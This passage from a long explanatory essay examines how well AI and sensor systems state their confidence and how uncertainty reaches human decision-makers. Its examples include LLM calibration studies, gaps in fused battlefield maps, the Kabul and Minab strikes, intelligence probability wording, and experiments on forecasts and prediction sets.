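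Training only for correct answers made calibration worse on all four datasets. On SimpleQA, the resulting model was about 99% confident on average but was right 5% of the time.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) corrected models' confidence without an answer key in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They had a model answer each of 400 questions twice and used agreement between the two answers as a proxy for correctness. Across 36 combinations of models and question sets, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 20 points to about 8 when the 400 questions came from the same set as the test questions.

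The method helped less when the questions came from elsewhere. With questions in other languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 13.5 to 7.6 points, and with other sets of general-knowledge and science questions it fell from 29 to about 16. Between two sets of maths problems the ECE hardly changed, and a simpler version of the method raised it from 10 to 14. The method also fails if a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

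*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers, so a model that doesn't know should decline to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%, but its hallucination rate is not among the three lowest the company lists, which are 1%, 12% and 13%.

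How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer matters a great deal to anyone who relies on its answers. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and all their guesses are wrong. If one guesses on 60% of the other 40 questions, 24 of its 84 answers will be wrong, or about 29%. If the other guesses on 5% of them, 2 of its 62 answers will be wrong, or about 3%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model knowledgeable. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the 1% rate belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* therefore treats accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of the company's overall index. The rate can also change quickly between releases. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that it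 fell by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an organisation has to measure it again whenever it updates its model.

### War, disasters and opponents

Cloud changes only how the images look, whereas a war also changes what is on the ground. In the decoy example, the image-recognition model's flags have a likelihood ratio of 9, so if 20% of sites contain a tank, a flag means a 69% chance of a tank. If an enemy masses its forces until half the sites contain one, that chance rises to 90%, and if it withdraws until only 5% do, the chance falls to 32%. In either case a confidence of 69% is now wrong, even though the camera and the model work exactly as before.

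Disasters are rare, so the records contain few of them, and a flood larger than any on record is outside the training data. A flood can also wash away the gauge measuring it, and storm clouds can hide it from optical satellites. As a result, the model often has the least relevant training and the worst data when people need it most.

Unlike weather, opponents can create shifts that deliberately target a model's weak spots. An enemy with a copy of the model can test camouflage patterns until the model confidently labels one "bush". Confident errors are more useful to the enemy, because a low-confidence label might prompt someone to check. Opponents also change their habits once they know about a sensor, as Hamas's planners reportedly did when they used wired telephones to avoid interception.

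Peacetime tests can't fully prepare a model for enemy interference with its sensor data. Exercises with smoke, decoys and jammed radios will give more useful results than clear-weather tests, but an enemy may use tricks that the exercise designers didn't include.

### Broader data, shift detectors and local checks

The strongest counterargument is that a shift exists only relative to what a model has already seen. If developers train and calibrate a model on cloudy images, cloud is no longer a shift. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the photograph encoders' advantage, because their developers commonly blur and recolour images during training. Panopticon's developers trained it to handle images from many sensors, which may be why it held up better than most satellite encoders. Finlay and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can learn to be cautious on questions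 it wasn't trained on.

The value of more sensor data depends on whether it covers conditions missing from the existing data. For a model trained only on images of clear fields, a few thousand cloudy images might help much more than a million more clear ones. However, nobody can collect examples of a trick that an enemy hasn't used yet.

A second approach is shift detection, in which a separate program compares each new image with the training data and warns the user if it looks too different. Lehmann and colleagues recommend that such programs use the encoder's internal output instead of the model's stated confidence, because the stated confidence failed when they most needed it. TARDIS, a detector of this type, has been tested on 17 kinds of shift in satellite images. It is not yet known whether these detectors can also produce better probabilities.

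A simple rule may be enough for some conditions. For example, software that measures cloud cover could withhold labels from any image that is mostly covered. Decoys are harder to catch with a rule, because a good decoy looks like the tanks in the training data.

The third approach, which has the strongest evidence, is to recalibrate the model on examples from the setting where it is used. Zollo and colleagues got their largest gains with questions from the same source as the test, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's prediction sets met their guarantee when they calibrated each model in the configuration it would be used in.

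A fairly small number of examples can be enough. Suppose the town records what happened on 40 days when its model forecast a 5% chance of a flood. The town should expect two floods if the forecast is right and six if the true rate is 15%. If it distrusts the model after five or more floods, it would catch the error 74% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. It could then replace the 5% with the flood rate in its own records, which would be above the 10% threshold for evacuating.

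If the only change is in how common tanks are, an analyst can update the odds that a flagged site has a tank without labelling any new images. The analyst multiplies those odds by the overall odds of a tank at the new rate and divides by the overall odds at the old rate. This requires a good estimate of the new rate and confidence that sites with and without tanks are each as likely to be flagged as before, which decoys would undermine.

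The approach works best where outcomes are soon known, as with rivers and fires. A military analyst may need a patrol to find out whether an object labelled as a tank really is one, and by the time 40 such results have come in, the enemy may have changed its methods. For surprise attacks there may be no local examples at all.

Recalibration also can't supply information that the sensors did not collect. Someone with labelled images of completely cloud-covered scenes could recalibrate Lehmann and colleagues' encoders until they gave about 15% to almost every answer. The encoders would then be calibrated but uninformative, like the model that forecasts 20% every day. Their low confidence would still help an analyst, who would know to ignore the image and ask for a radar pass.

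## What a fused picture leaves out

False completeness is the impression that a display shows everything relevant when instruments never observed parts of the situation, or software never modelled them. A low confidence score can flag a cloudy image for an analyst, but an ordinary map doesn't mark a valley that no satellite photographed, so the valley looks empty.

Data fusion can strengthen this impression. A dispatcher with three separate camera feeds can see that none of them points into the canyon, but someone looking at a single map made from the three feeds can't. Four kinds of omission can go unnoticed in this way:

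- Nobody observed a certain place or time. A drone watches a road until 11 a.m., and a convoy uses it at noon.
- A reading has gone out of date. The map still marks a building as a barracks after the soldiers have moved out.
- The software has merged its sources, so nobody can see where a mark came from or whether two marks came from the same report.
- The software lacks a category for what is really happening. A program that sorts vehicles into tanks and trucks will call an ambulance one or the other.

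### Accurate scores on an incomplete map

A perfectly calibrated probability beside every object on the map would not correct any of these omissions. Suppose a map shows ten vehicles in a valley, each with 90% confidence, and about nine of them were there when the satellite passed. But the satellite saw only 60% of the valley. If vehicles were equally common throughout the valley and the satellite missed none in the part it saw, about six more were in the rest, and none of the scores account for them.

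The scores also apply only to the moment the photograph was taken. If each vehicle has a 10% chance of leaving in any given hour, on average fewer than five of the ten will still be there six hours later, but the map will still show 90% beside each.

Suppose that two of the ten marks come from a single intercepted message, so they are right or wrong together. The chance that both are wrong is 10%. A commander who thinks they come from separate reports will put that chance at 1%, even though each mark's 90% score is correct.

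Even ten correct labels don't show why the vehicles are there. Israeli officers got that kind of question wrong on the night before October 7.

Software can correct for the age of data by lowering each score as time passes. Programs that track aircraft do something similar, widening the area where a plane might be until the next radar return. But this correction requires knowing how fast things change, and it can't account for an unseen vehicle, which isn't on the map and so has no score to lower.

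### Gauges on one of two rivers

Suppose the river town's floods come equally often from two tributaries, but the town has gauges on only one. The gauges detect 90% of that tributary's floods and never give a false alarm. As before, the chance of a flood is 20%, evacuating costs 10 units and an unwarned flood costs 100.

Tonight the gauges are silent. How much this should reassure the town depends on their coverage, the share of floods that they could have observed, which is 50%:

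P(silence | flood) = 1 − coverage × detection rate = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

The gauges are silent before 55% of floods and always silent when no flood is coming, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.55. It lowers the probability of a flood from 20% to 12%, which is still above the 10% threshold for evacuation, so the town should evacuate. Software that assumes full coverage would use a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and report a probability of 2.4%, and the town would not evacuate.

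| Gauges | Flood probability the town uses after silence | Choice after silence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Evacuate | 10 |
| One tributary, and the town knows it | 12% | Evacuate | 10 |
| One tributary, but the town assumes both | 2.4% | Stay | 11.9 |
| Both tributaries | 2.4% | Stay | 3.8 |

The town that misinterprets the absence of an alarm does worse than a town with no gauges, even though every alarm it receives is correct. A confidence score of 100% beside each alarm would be perfectly calibrated, but all the harm occurs on nights with no alarm, and therefore no score.

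More gauges on the same tributary wouldn't help. Even if they were perfect, there would be an 11% chance of a flood when they gave no warning, so the town would still have to leave. Staying without a warning is justified only if the gauges cover more than about 62% of floods. A set of gauges on the other tributary would cut the expected loss from 10 to 3.8.

Unlike a river, an enemy may deliberately avoid the sensors. Suppose the sensors watch one of two roads, and an attacker who knows this takes the other nine times out of ten. With the same starting figures, silence from the sensors lowers the probability of an attack only from 20% to 18.5%.

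### Eight hours of video in Kabul

After a suicide bombing at Kabul airport on 26 August 2021, US forces evacuating people from there expected another attack. On 29 August, they were acting on intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Toyota Corolla, CBS News reported. A strike cell in Qatar followed a man driving such a car around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. After about eight hours of aerial surveillance, a drone fired a missile at the car. The driver, Zamarai Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

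The video showed where the car went, how Ahmadi drove and what people loaded into the car. It could not show what was inside a package or whom Ahmadi worked for, so analysts inferred both. They wrongly concluded that the package contained explosives, according to parts of a US Central Command investigation that The New York Times obtained and Truthout quotes. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, writes that they also used his driving habits to judge whether he was a militant.

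The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that he found no breach of the law and no criminal negligence by any individual, and that he described an "aggregate process breakdown". The review also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch, according to Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

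Said stressed that the strike team had the same data as the reviewers but had to digest it in hours, while the reviewers had weeks. His remark, quoted in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, suggests that the team needed more time rather than another drone. But the reviewers also knew the outcome before they watched the video, which makes a child much easier to spot. The Pentagon has classified the full report, so outsiders can't judge how clear the evidence was.

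A missing explanation can do more harm the longer an analyst watches. Suppose that of 100 white Corollas, one carries a bomb, 90 are on ordinary errands and 9 are making deliveries. Each stop to load something is three times as likely for the bomber or a delivery driver as for someone on an errand. An analyst who considers only bombs and errands will be 99.8% sure of a bomb after ten such stops. An analyst who also considers deliveries can never get above 10%, however long the video runs, because a delivery explains the stops as well as a bomb does.

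The original assumption also influenced what officials said after the strike. Central Command's spokesman said that day that secondary explosions showed the car had contained a substantial amount of explosives, and that there were no indications of civilian casualties. Within three hours of the strike, its own analysts believed three children were dead, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. The Pentagon admitted the mistake in September.

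### Old data and a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, and other Iranian counts are somewhat lower.

The school is beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building used to be part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016, watchtowers had gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. People briefed on a preliminary Pentagon investigation told the newspaper it had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the building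 a military target.

The role of old data is therefore fairly well established, although the Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-September. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains why the error lasted so long. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff then reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Repeated reviews that all start from the same old label provide much less confirmation than a commander might assume.

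Citing CNN's sources, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this is right, the software did show that the data were old, and a better display would not have been enough. But the sources are unnamed, and no official report has confirmed their account.

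A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by striking recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission also said that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The New York Times' account of the preliminary inquiry does not include this claim. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, but has acknowledged that old intelligence may have played a part.

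US forces certainly used AI in the campaign, but its role is much less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

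None of this shows that AI picked the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said that the base was probably on a list the military had built up over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. These sources were unnamed and spoke within weeks of the strike. It is not publicly known whether Maven displayed the school to anyone that day, or with what label.

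The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens.

Speed makes old data more dangerous because more strikes use it before anyone notices a problem. Suppose each label on a target list was 99% likely to be right when an analyst wrote it, and 1% of military buildings are converted to civilian use each year. After seven years, 92% of the labels are still right. A command that strikes 1,000 such targets would expect 10 mistakes but make about 77. If comparing each site with a current image takes ten minutes, checking the whole list takes 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. That would be a small amount of work compared with the staff time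 Maven saves.

### Judging a system by its fit

Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, thinks that armies focus too much on whether an AI model is reliable. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he argues that reliability is a good standard for a model that identifies vehicles, because an operator can check its answers and engineers can retrain it. It is a poor standard for a model that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it rested on a spurious correlation.

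Pfaff uses a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data and computing power can help find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. Heuer similarly distinguished data-driven from conceptually driven analysis.

Pfaff also cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time and its wary operators catch 95% of the errors, so 0.5% of its outputs are uncaught errors. A better system is wrong only 2% of the time, but its relaxed operators catch only half the errors, so 1% get through. If they still caught 80%, only 0.4% would get through and the better system would be safer. Their claim is therefore true only if people's attention drops far enough, which an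 army can measure in exercises.

Instead of testing the model alone, Pfaff would judge how well the people, software and procedures together fit the environment they work in. He divides this into three parts:

- Representational fit is whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without costing its users too much effort.
- Inferential fit is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the context.
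- Output and adaptive fit is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback leads people to revise their picture.

Commanders and staff would assess all three in every decision cycle and look for signs that their understanding was drifting from events. In an example from Pfaff's longer monograph, *Fighting with Data* (2026), a model flags a group of armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defensive position and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences, and have the model search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea.

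Considering alternative explanations deals with missing hypotheses better than a reliability score does. In Kabul, a team doing this would have asked what else could explain a man loading packages into a Corolla, and what evidence would tell the explanations apart.

Pfaff's framework also covers what happened after the Minab strike, which no test of a model would cover. Militaries normally assess a strike in three stages, ending with a thorough review of all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said the first two stages were complete within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July. Central Command had also restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Either way,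 little of what was learned reached the people who needed it, which is a failure of adaptive fit.

The framework is less useful for explaining the strike itself. Whether a building is a school is a puzzle, and the ordinary standards for such questions, such as the source and age of the data, would have been enough if anyone had enforced them. Predictions of enemy behaviour are also less of a mystery than Pfaff suggests. An attack either happens or doesn't, so anyone can compare stated probabilities with outcomes over many predictions. Plans are harder to judge because nobody sees what the rejected plans would have achieved.

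Another problem is that adaptation depends on errors that people survive and notice. Pfaff compares an army to a predator, which only needs to catch enough prey to live. That standard may be reasonable for finding enemy trucks, but a commander can't treat a strike on a school as an acceptable error.

### The case for a shared map

Defenders of integrated systems can reply that no commander has a complete picture, and that scattered reports, the alternative to a fused picture, may leave out even more. Pfaff accepts much of this and says the military is justified in seeking a decision advantage through integration.

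Minab is good evidence for the reply. The analyst's note had existed for about seven years, and a database connected to the analyst's tool could have shown it to the people who approved the strike. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and Albergotti argues that an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. The failures before October 7 also support connecting what an organisation knows, since Israel's chief of staff had never heard of the Jericho Wall plan.

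The two-tributary example shows when the reply holds. The gauges did no harm to a town that knew they covered only one tributary, but a town that assumed full coverage did worse than one with no gauges. An incomplete map likewise helps if its users can tell an empty area from an unobserved one. Scattered reports make some gaps obvious, because a commander who hears nothing from a sector may wonder why.

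Sharing data also spreads errors. The Defense Intelligence Agency's label reached Central Command because the two organisations shared data. Ten units using one map will all make the same mistake, whereas with separate maps they would make different mistakes and one might notice another's.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut human review short. He has also said that targeting declined as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for those jobs. Connecting the databases would solve only part of the problem, because somebody has to examine the mismatches that software finds.

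### Transparency in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both positions. Drones watch the front day and night, and Ukrainian units share a digital map called Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in November 2023 that each side could see everything the other was doing. Drones have made gathering vehicles near the front so dangerous that both armies often send infantry forward in groups of a few soldiers. A shared picture clearly works for finding vehicles in open ground.

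The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that cover, concealment and dispersion still protect armies that use them well, and that tank losses in Ukraine were not unusual by the standards of the world wars. Some military writers instead conclude that the battlefield has become transparent and that surprise is now close to impossible.

Later events supported Biddle on surprise. On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within a week their commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said they controlled about 1,000 square kilometres. Ukraine had kept the plan secret even from many of its own soldiers and jammed Russian drones during the assault. But press reports at the time said Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, had dismissed warnings of a build-up near the border. Russian sensors could detect troops in the area but couldn't show what they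 were going to do.

Weather can also open gaps. In late 2025, Russian soldiers entered the city of Pokrovsk under fog that hampered Ukrainian drones. Decoys can mislead too. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden replicas of US rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) warned that camouflage can defeat automatic targeting, and saw a danger in the Minab strike that is familiar from semi-autonomous weapons.

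Pfaff's emphasis on adaptation fits this war, since each side has repeatedly changed its tactics as the other's sensors improved. But that doesn't count against shared maps, because Delta helps Ukrainian units notice those changes. Neither argument has been properly tested, because no comparable force fought the same battles without a shared map, and most figures on what the sensors achieved come from the armies.

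DeepState, a Ukrainian group that publishes an online map of the front, colours uncertain ground grey. When small groups of Russian infantry slipped between Ukrainian positions in Pokrovsk, much of the city turned grey on its map. A map with a single front line would have assigned every street to one army or the other.

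## How to communicate uncertainty so that people use it

DeepState shows uncertainty by marking streets grey, which a soldier can read at a glance. Software can do this in other ways too, and researchers have tested some of them on pilots, students and online volunteers. Showing uncertainty helps only if people notice it, understand it and would act differently because of it.

A decision-support system could give its users any of these:

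- **A probability for a defined event:** there is a 12% chance that the river will top its banks at the bridge before midnight tomorrow.
- **A range:** the river will peak between 3.1 and 4.4 metres, with 90% probability.
- **A set of candidate answers:** this is a flooded field or a rice paddy.
- **The quality and independence of the sources:** both reports come from the same intercepted call.
- **Coverage:** the gauges can detect floods from only one of the two tributaries.
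- **Rival hypotheses:** the vehicles may be preparing an attack or taking part in an exercise.
- **Evidence that would change the answer:** a reading below 2 metres at the upper gauge would bring the chance of a flood under 10%.
- **An abstention:** there is too much cloud to label this image.

"High flood risk" can't replace the first item because it doesn't specify an event or a deadline, so nobody can check afterwards whether it was right or calibrate it.

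### Words and numbers

In 1951, US intelligence estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked what the phrase meant. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

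Agencies went on using undefined terms for decades. According to National Intelligence University (2024), the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that contained unexplained confidence language. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well agencies express uncertainty, and a directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, followed in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies. Analysts who put a likelihood into words must choose from two sets of terms:

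| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive doesn't require analysts to print the percentages, and readers guess them badly. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people to read statements containing these terms and say what numbers they thought the writer meant. On average, their answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time without a guide and 66% of the time when the range appeared in brackets right after the term. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader hovered over the term, made little difference.

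Even a reader who knows the scale by heart may not learn enough from it to make a decision. The river town should evacuate if the chance of a flood exceeds 10%, but "very unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 20%. At 6% the town should stay, while at 19% staying has an expected loss of 19 units, compared with 10 for leaving. The range also widens when a conclusion combines several judgments. If a conclusion requires three independent things to be true, and each is "likely" (55% to 80%), its probability could be anywhere from 17% to 51%. Dhami (2018) warns that errors of this sort can compound when agencies build on each other's reports.

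People generally prefer to state their own uncertainty in words, as Dhami notes, and some practitioners defend this. One wrote in The Cipher Brief that the official scale is "restrictive and cumbersome", that analysts rarely use it, and that the best intelligence is often a quick phone call or email. The writer had sat through debates over whether something was likely or very likely when the customer only needed to know that it was likely.

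That complaint about the debates is fair, but it is a poor reason to avoid numbers. "About 30%" takes no longer to say on the phone than "very unlikely". The same writer used a number to explain a verbal estimate, judging that analysts were "quite unlikely" to use the scale and adding in brackets that this meant less than 30% of the time.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an event, from confidence, which is how good a basis the analyst has for the judgment, including the amount and quality of the sources. It bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence, because a reader of "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily confuse the two.

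Suppose two forecasters each give the river town a 12% chance of a flood. One has fifty years of records. The other has only a rough impression, but expects a call to the dam upstream to show that the true chance is either 2% or 22%, with equal probability. If the town must decide at once, the forecasts are equivalent and it should leave. If it can wait for the call, it is better off with the second forecast. Half the time it will stay, with an expected loss of 2, and half the time it will leave, with a loss of 10. The average loss is 6, which is 4 less than if it left at once. A town with the first forecast has little to gain from waiting.

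A confidence level mainly helps people decide whether to look for more evidence before they act. AI developers who work with intelligence agencies can easily be misunderstood, because a classifier's "80% confidence" is what the intelligence directive ICD 203 calls a likelihood. An analyst trained on ICD 203 might take it to mean that the evidence is good, but a model can give 80% to a label based on one blurred photograph.

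The directive also calls for much of the rest of the list above. Analysts should describe the age and possible bias of their sources and say whether an enemy may have planted them. They should also identify information gaps, weigh alternative hypotheses, and name indicators that would change their judgment. But the directive discourages analysts from abstaining from difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

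### Salting the roads

The best evidence that ordinary people can use probabilities comes from experiments using a computer game about icy roads. Joslyn and LeClerc published the research in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), and LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes a series of these experiments in detail.

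In the first, 304 students each ran a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Every day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore pays when the chance of freezing is at least one in six, or 17%. Players won real money if they finished with enough of their budget.

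All players saw a temperature, such as 35°F. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, some saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100, and some saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% rule. Half the forecasts had twice the typical error of the others. The table shows the average extra cost per day compared with perfect play, for players who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

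| Forecast | Accurate forecasts | Inaccurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 |

These costs are expected values, so luck with the weather doesn't affect them. Players given either kind of probability did clearly better than those given only the temperature. They also trusted the forecasts more, rating their trust at 2.6 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.1 for the temperature-only group. The two ways of stating the probability worked about equally well.

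The probabilities helped most when the forecasts got worse. With a larger error, a forecast of 35°F leaves a greater chance of freezing, so players should have salted more often. On comparable days, players who saw that chance salted 72% of the time, up from 64%. Players who didn't see it lost faith in the forecasts and salted slightly less, 58% of the time, down from 63%.

LeClerc also found that players who started with the inaccurate forecasts got no measurable benefit from the probabilities, either then or after the forecasts improved. An organisation that introduces a new system during its hardest month may therefore get less benefit from it later. Many players also used the wrong threshold for salting. Those who described using a percentage cutoff put it at 31% on average, and hardly anyone compared the cost of salting with the penalty. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and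 23%, players who knew it salted less often than players who didn't.

Telling people what to do helped less than one might expect. In a second experiment, neither a worked explanation of the 17% rule nor an account of its long-run benefits made the advice more effective. In a third, players given both advice and a probability had expected costs of $1,034 to $1,054 a day, compared with $1,121 for players given only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but the evidence that the advice added anything is weak. No group in that experiment saw a probability without advice, and players given both still failed to salt on 51% to 60% of the days just above the threshold, about as often as players given neither.

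The players were students with little at stake, and the probabilities they were given were accurate, which may not be true in practice. Still, *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* (Joslyn, 2021) reports that such benefits extend to a broad range of people, with or without higher education. Joslyn adds that the format has to fit the decision. For a road manager, the chance of freezing is much more useful than the chance that the forecast is off by more than three degrees.

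### Pilots, soldiers and maps

Professionals can also use a system's changing confidence when they have only seconds to act. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall. The others saw continual updates of its confidence in its current advice.

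The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the network's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working. An overall reliability figure can't help a pilot tell good advice from bad on a particular approach. With 15 pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Where the uncertainty is displayed also matters. In 2011 Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested displays for a combat identification aid, which helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. In a simulated firefight, people relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two appeared separately.

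*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing, on a tactical map, how probable each of the software's target identifications was. Users who saw the probability in a label beside the target had better situation awareness than users who had to hover over a dot to see it, partly because the labels required no action. The sample was small, and the result doesn't show whether displaying probabilities leads to better decisions. But it agrees with Wintle's finding about pop-up notes. Designers who hide uncertainty behind a hover or a click should assume that many users will never see it.

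### Sets of possible answers

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers that gets longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object that flashed up for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some worked alone, some always saw the model's top three answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer equally often.

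People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three answers on all three tasks, with 59% against 55% on the emotion task. Part of the gain came from the conformal sets being shorter, at 1.7 to 2.5 answers on average. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the emotion sets from 2.5 to 2.8 answers, accuracy fell to 57%. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

Cresswell and colleagues used tasks with 10 to 20 possible labels and the kind of data they had calibrated the sets for. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test. Its 599 participants chose among 1,000 labels, and three quarters of the images had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which the model hadn't been calibrated for. Participants saw either no AI output, the model's top answer with its confidence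 score, its top ten answers with their confidence scores, or a conformal set.

On corrupted images that the model still found easy, the single answer worked best. People were right 90% of the time with it, 86% with ten answers and 80% with a set. The hard corrupted images gave a very different picture:

| Average length of the set | No AI | Top answer | Top ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
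| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The model's top answer was wrong for 19 of these 20 images, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction. The sets included the right answer for 18 of the 20, but only because they were so long. The sets helped a great deal in the first row, but in the second, people read through about 90 labels and did no better than those who saw only the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions in such cases. A system could identify them by the length of the set, which can be measured without knowing the right answer.

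People's preferences aren't a reliable guide to which display to buy. Participants with conformal sets said they would pay $1.78 on average to have them for another round, although they had earned only about 98 cents more with the sets than working alone. Offers for the other two displays were almost the same.

Both experiments used models that are now several years old. Better models give shorter sets, and Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal sets helped people much more when a model that was right 83% of the time replaced one that was right 61% of the time. Current models should therefore make the sets more useful on familiar images. This may not hold for unfamiliar images, because in Lehmann and colleagues' 2026 cloud tests, models still gave high confidence on images they couldn't classify.

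### Language models that hedge

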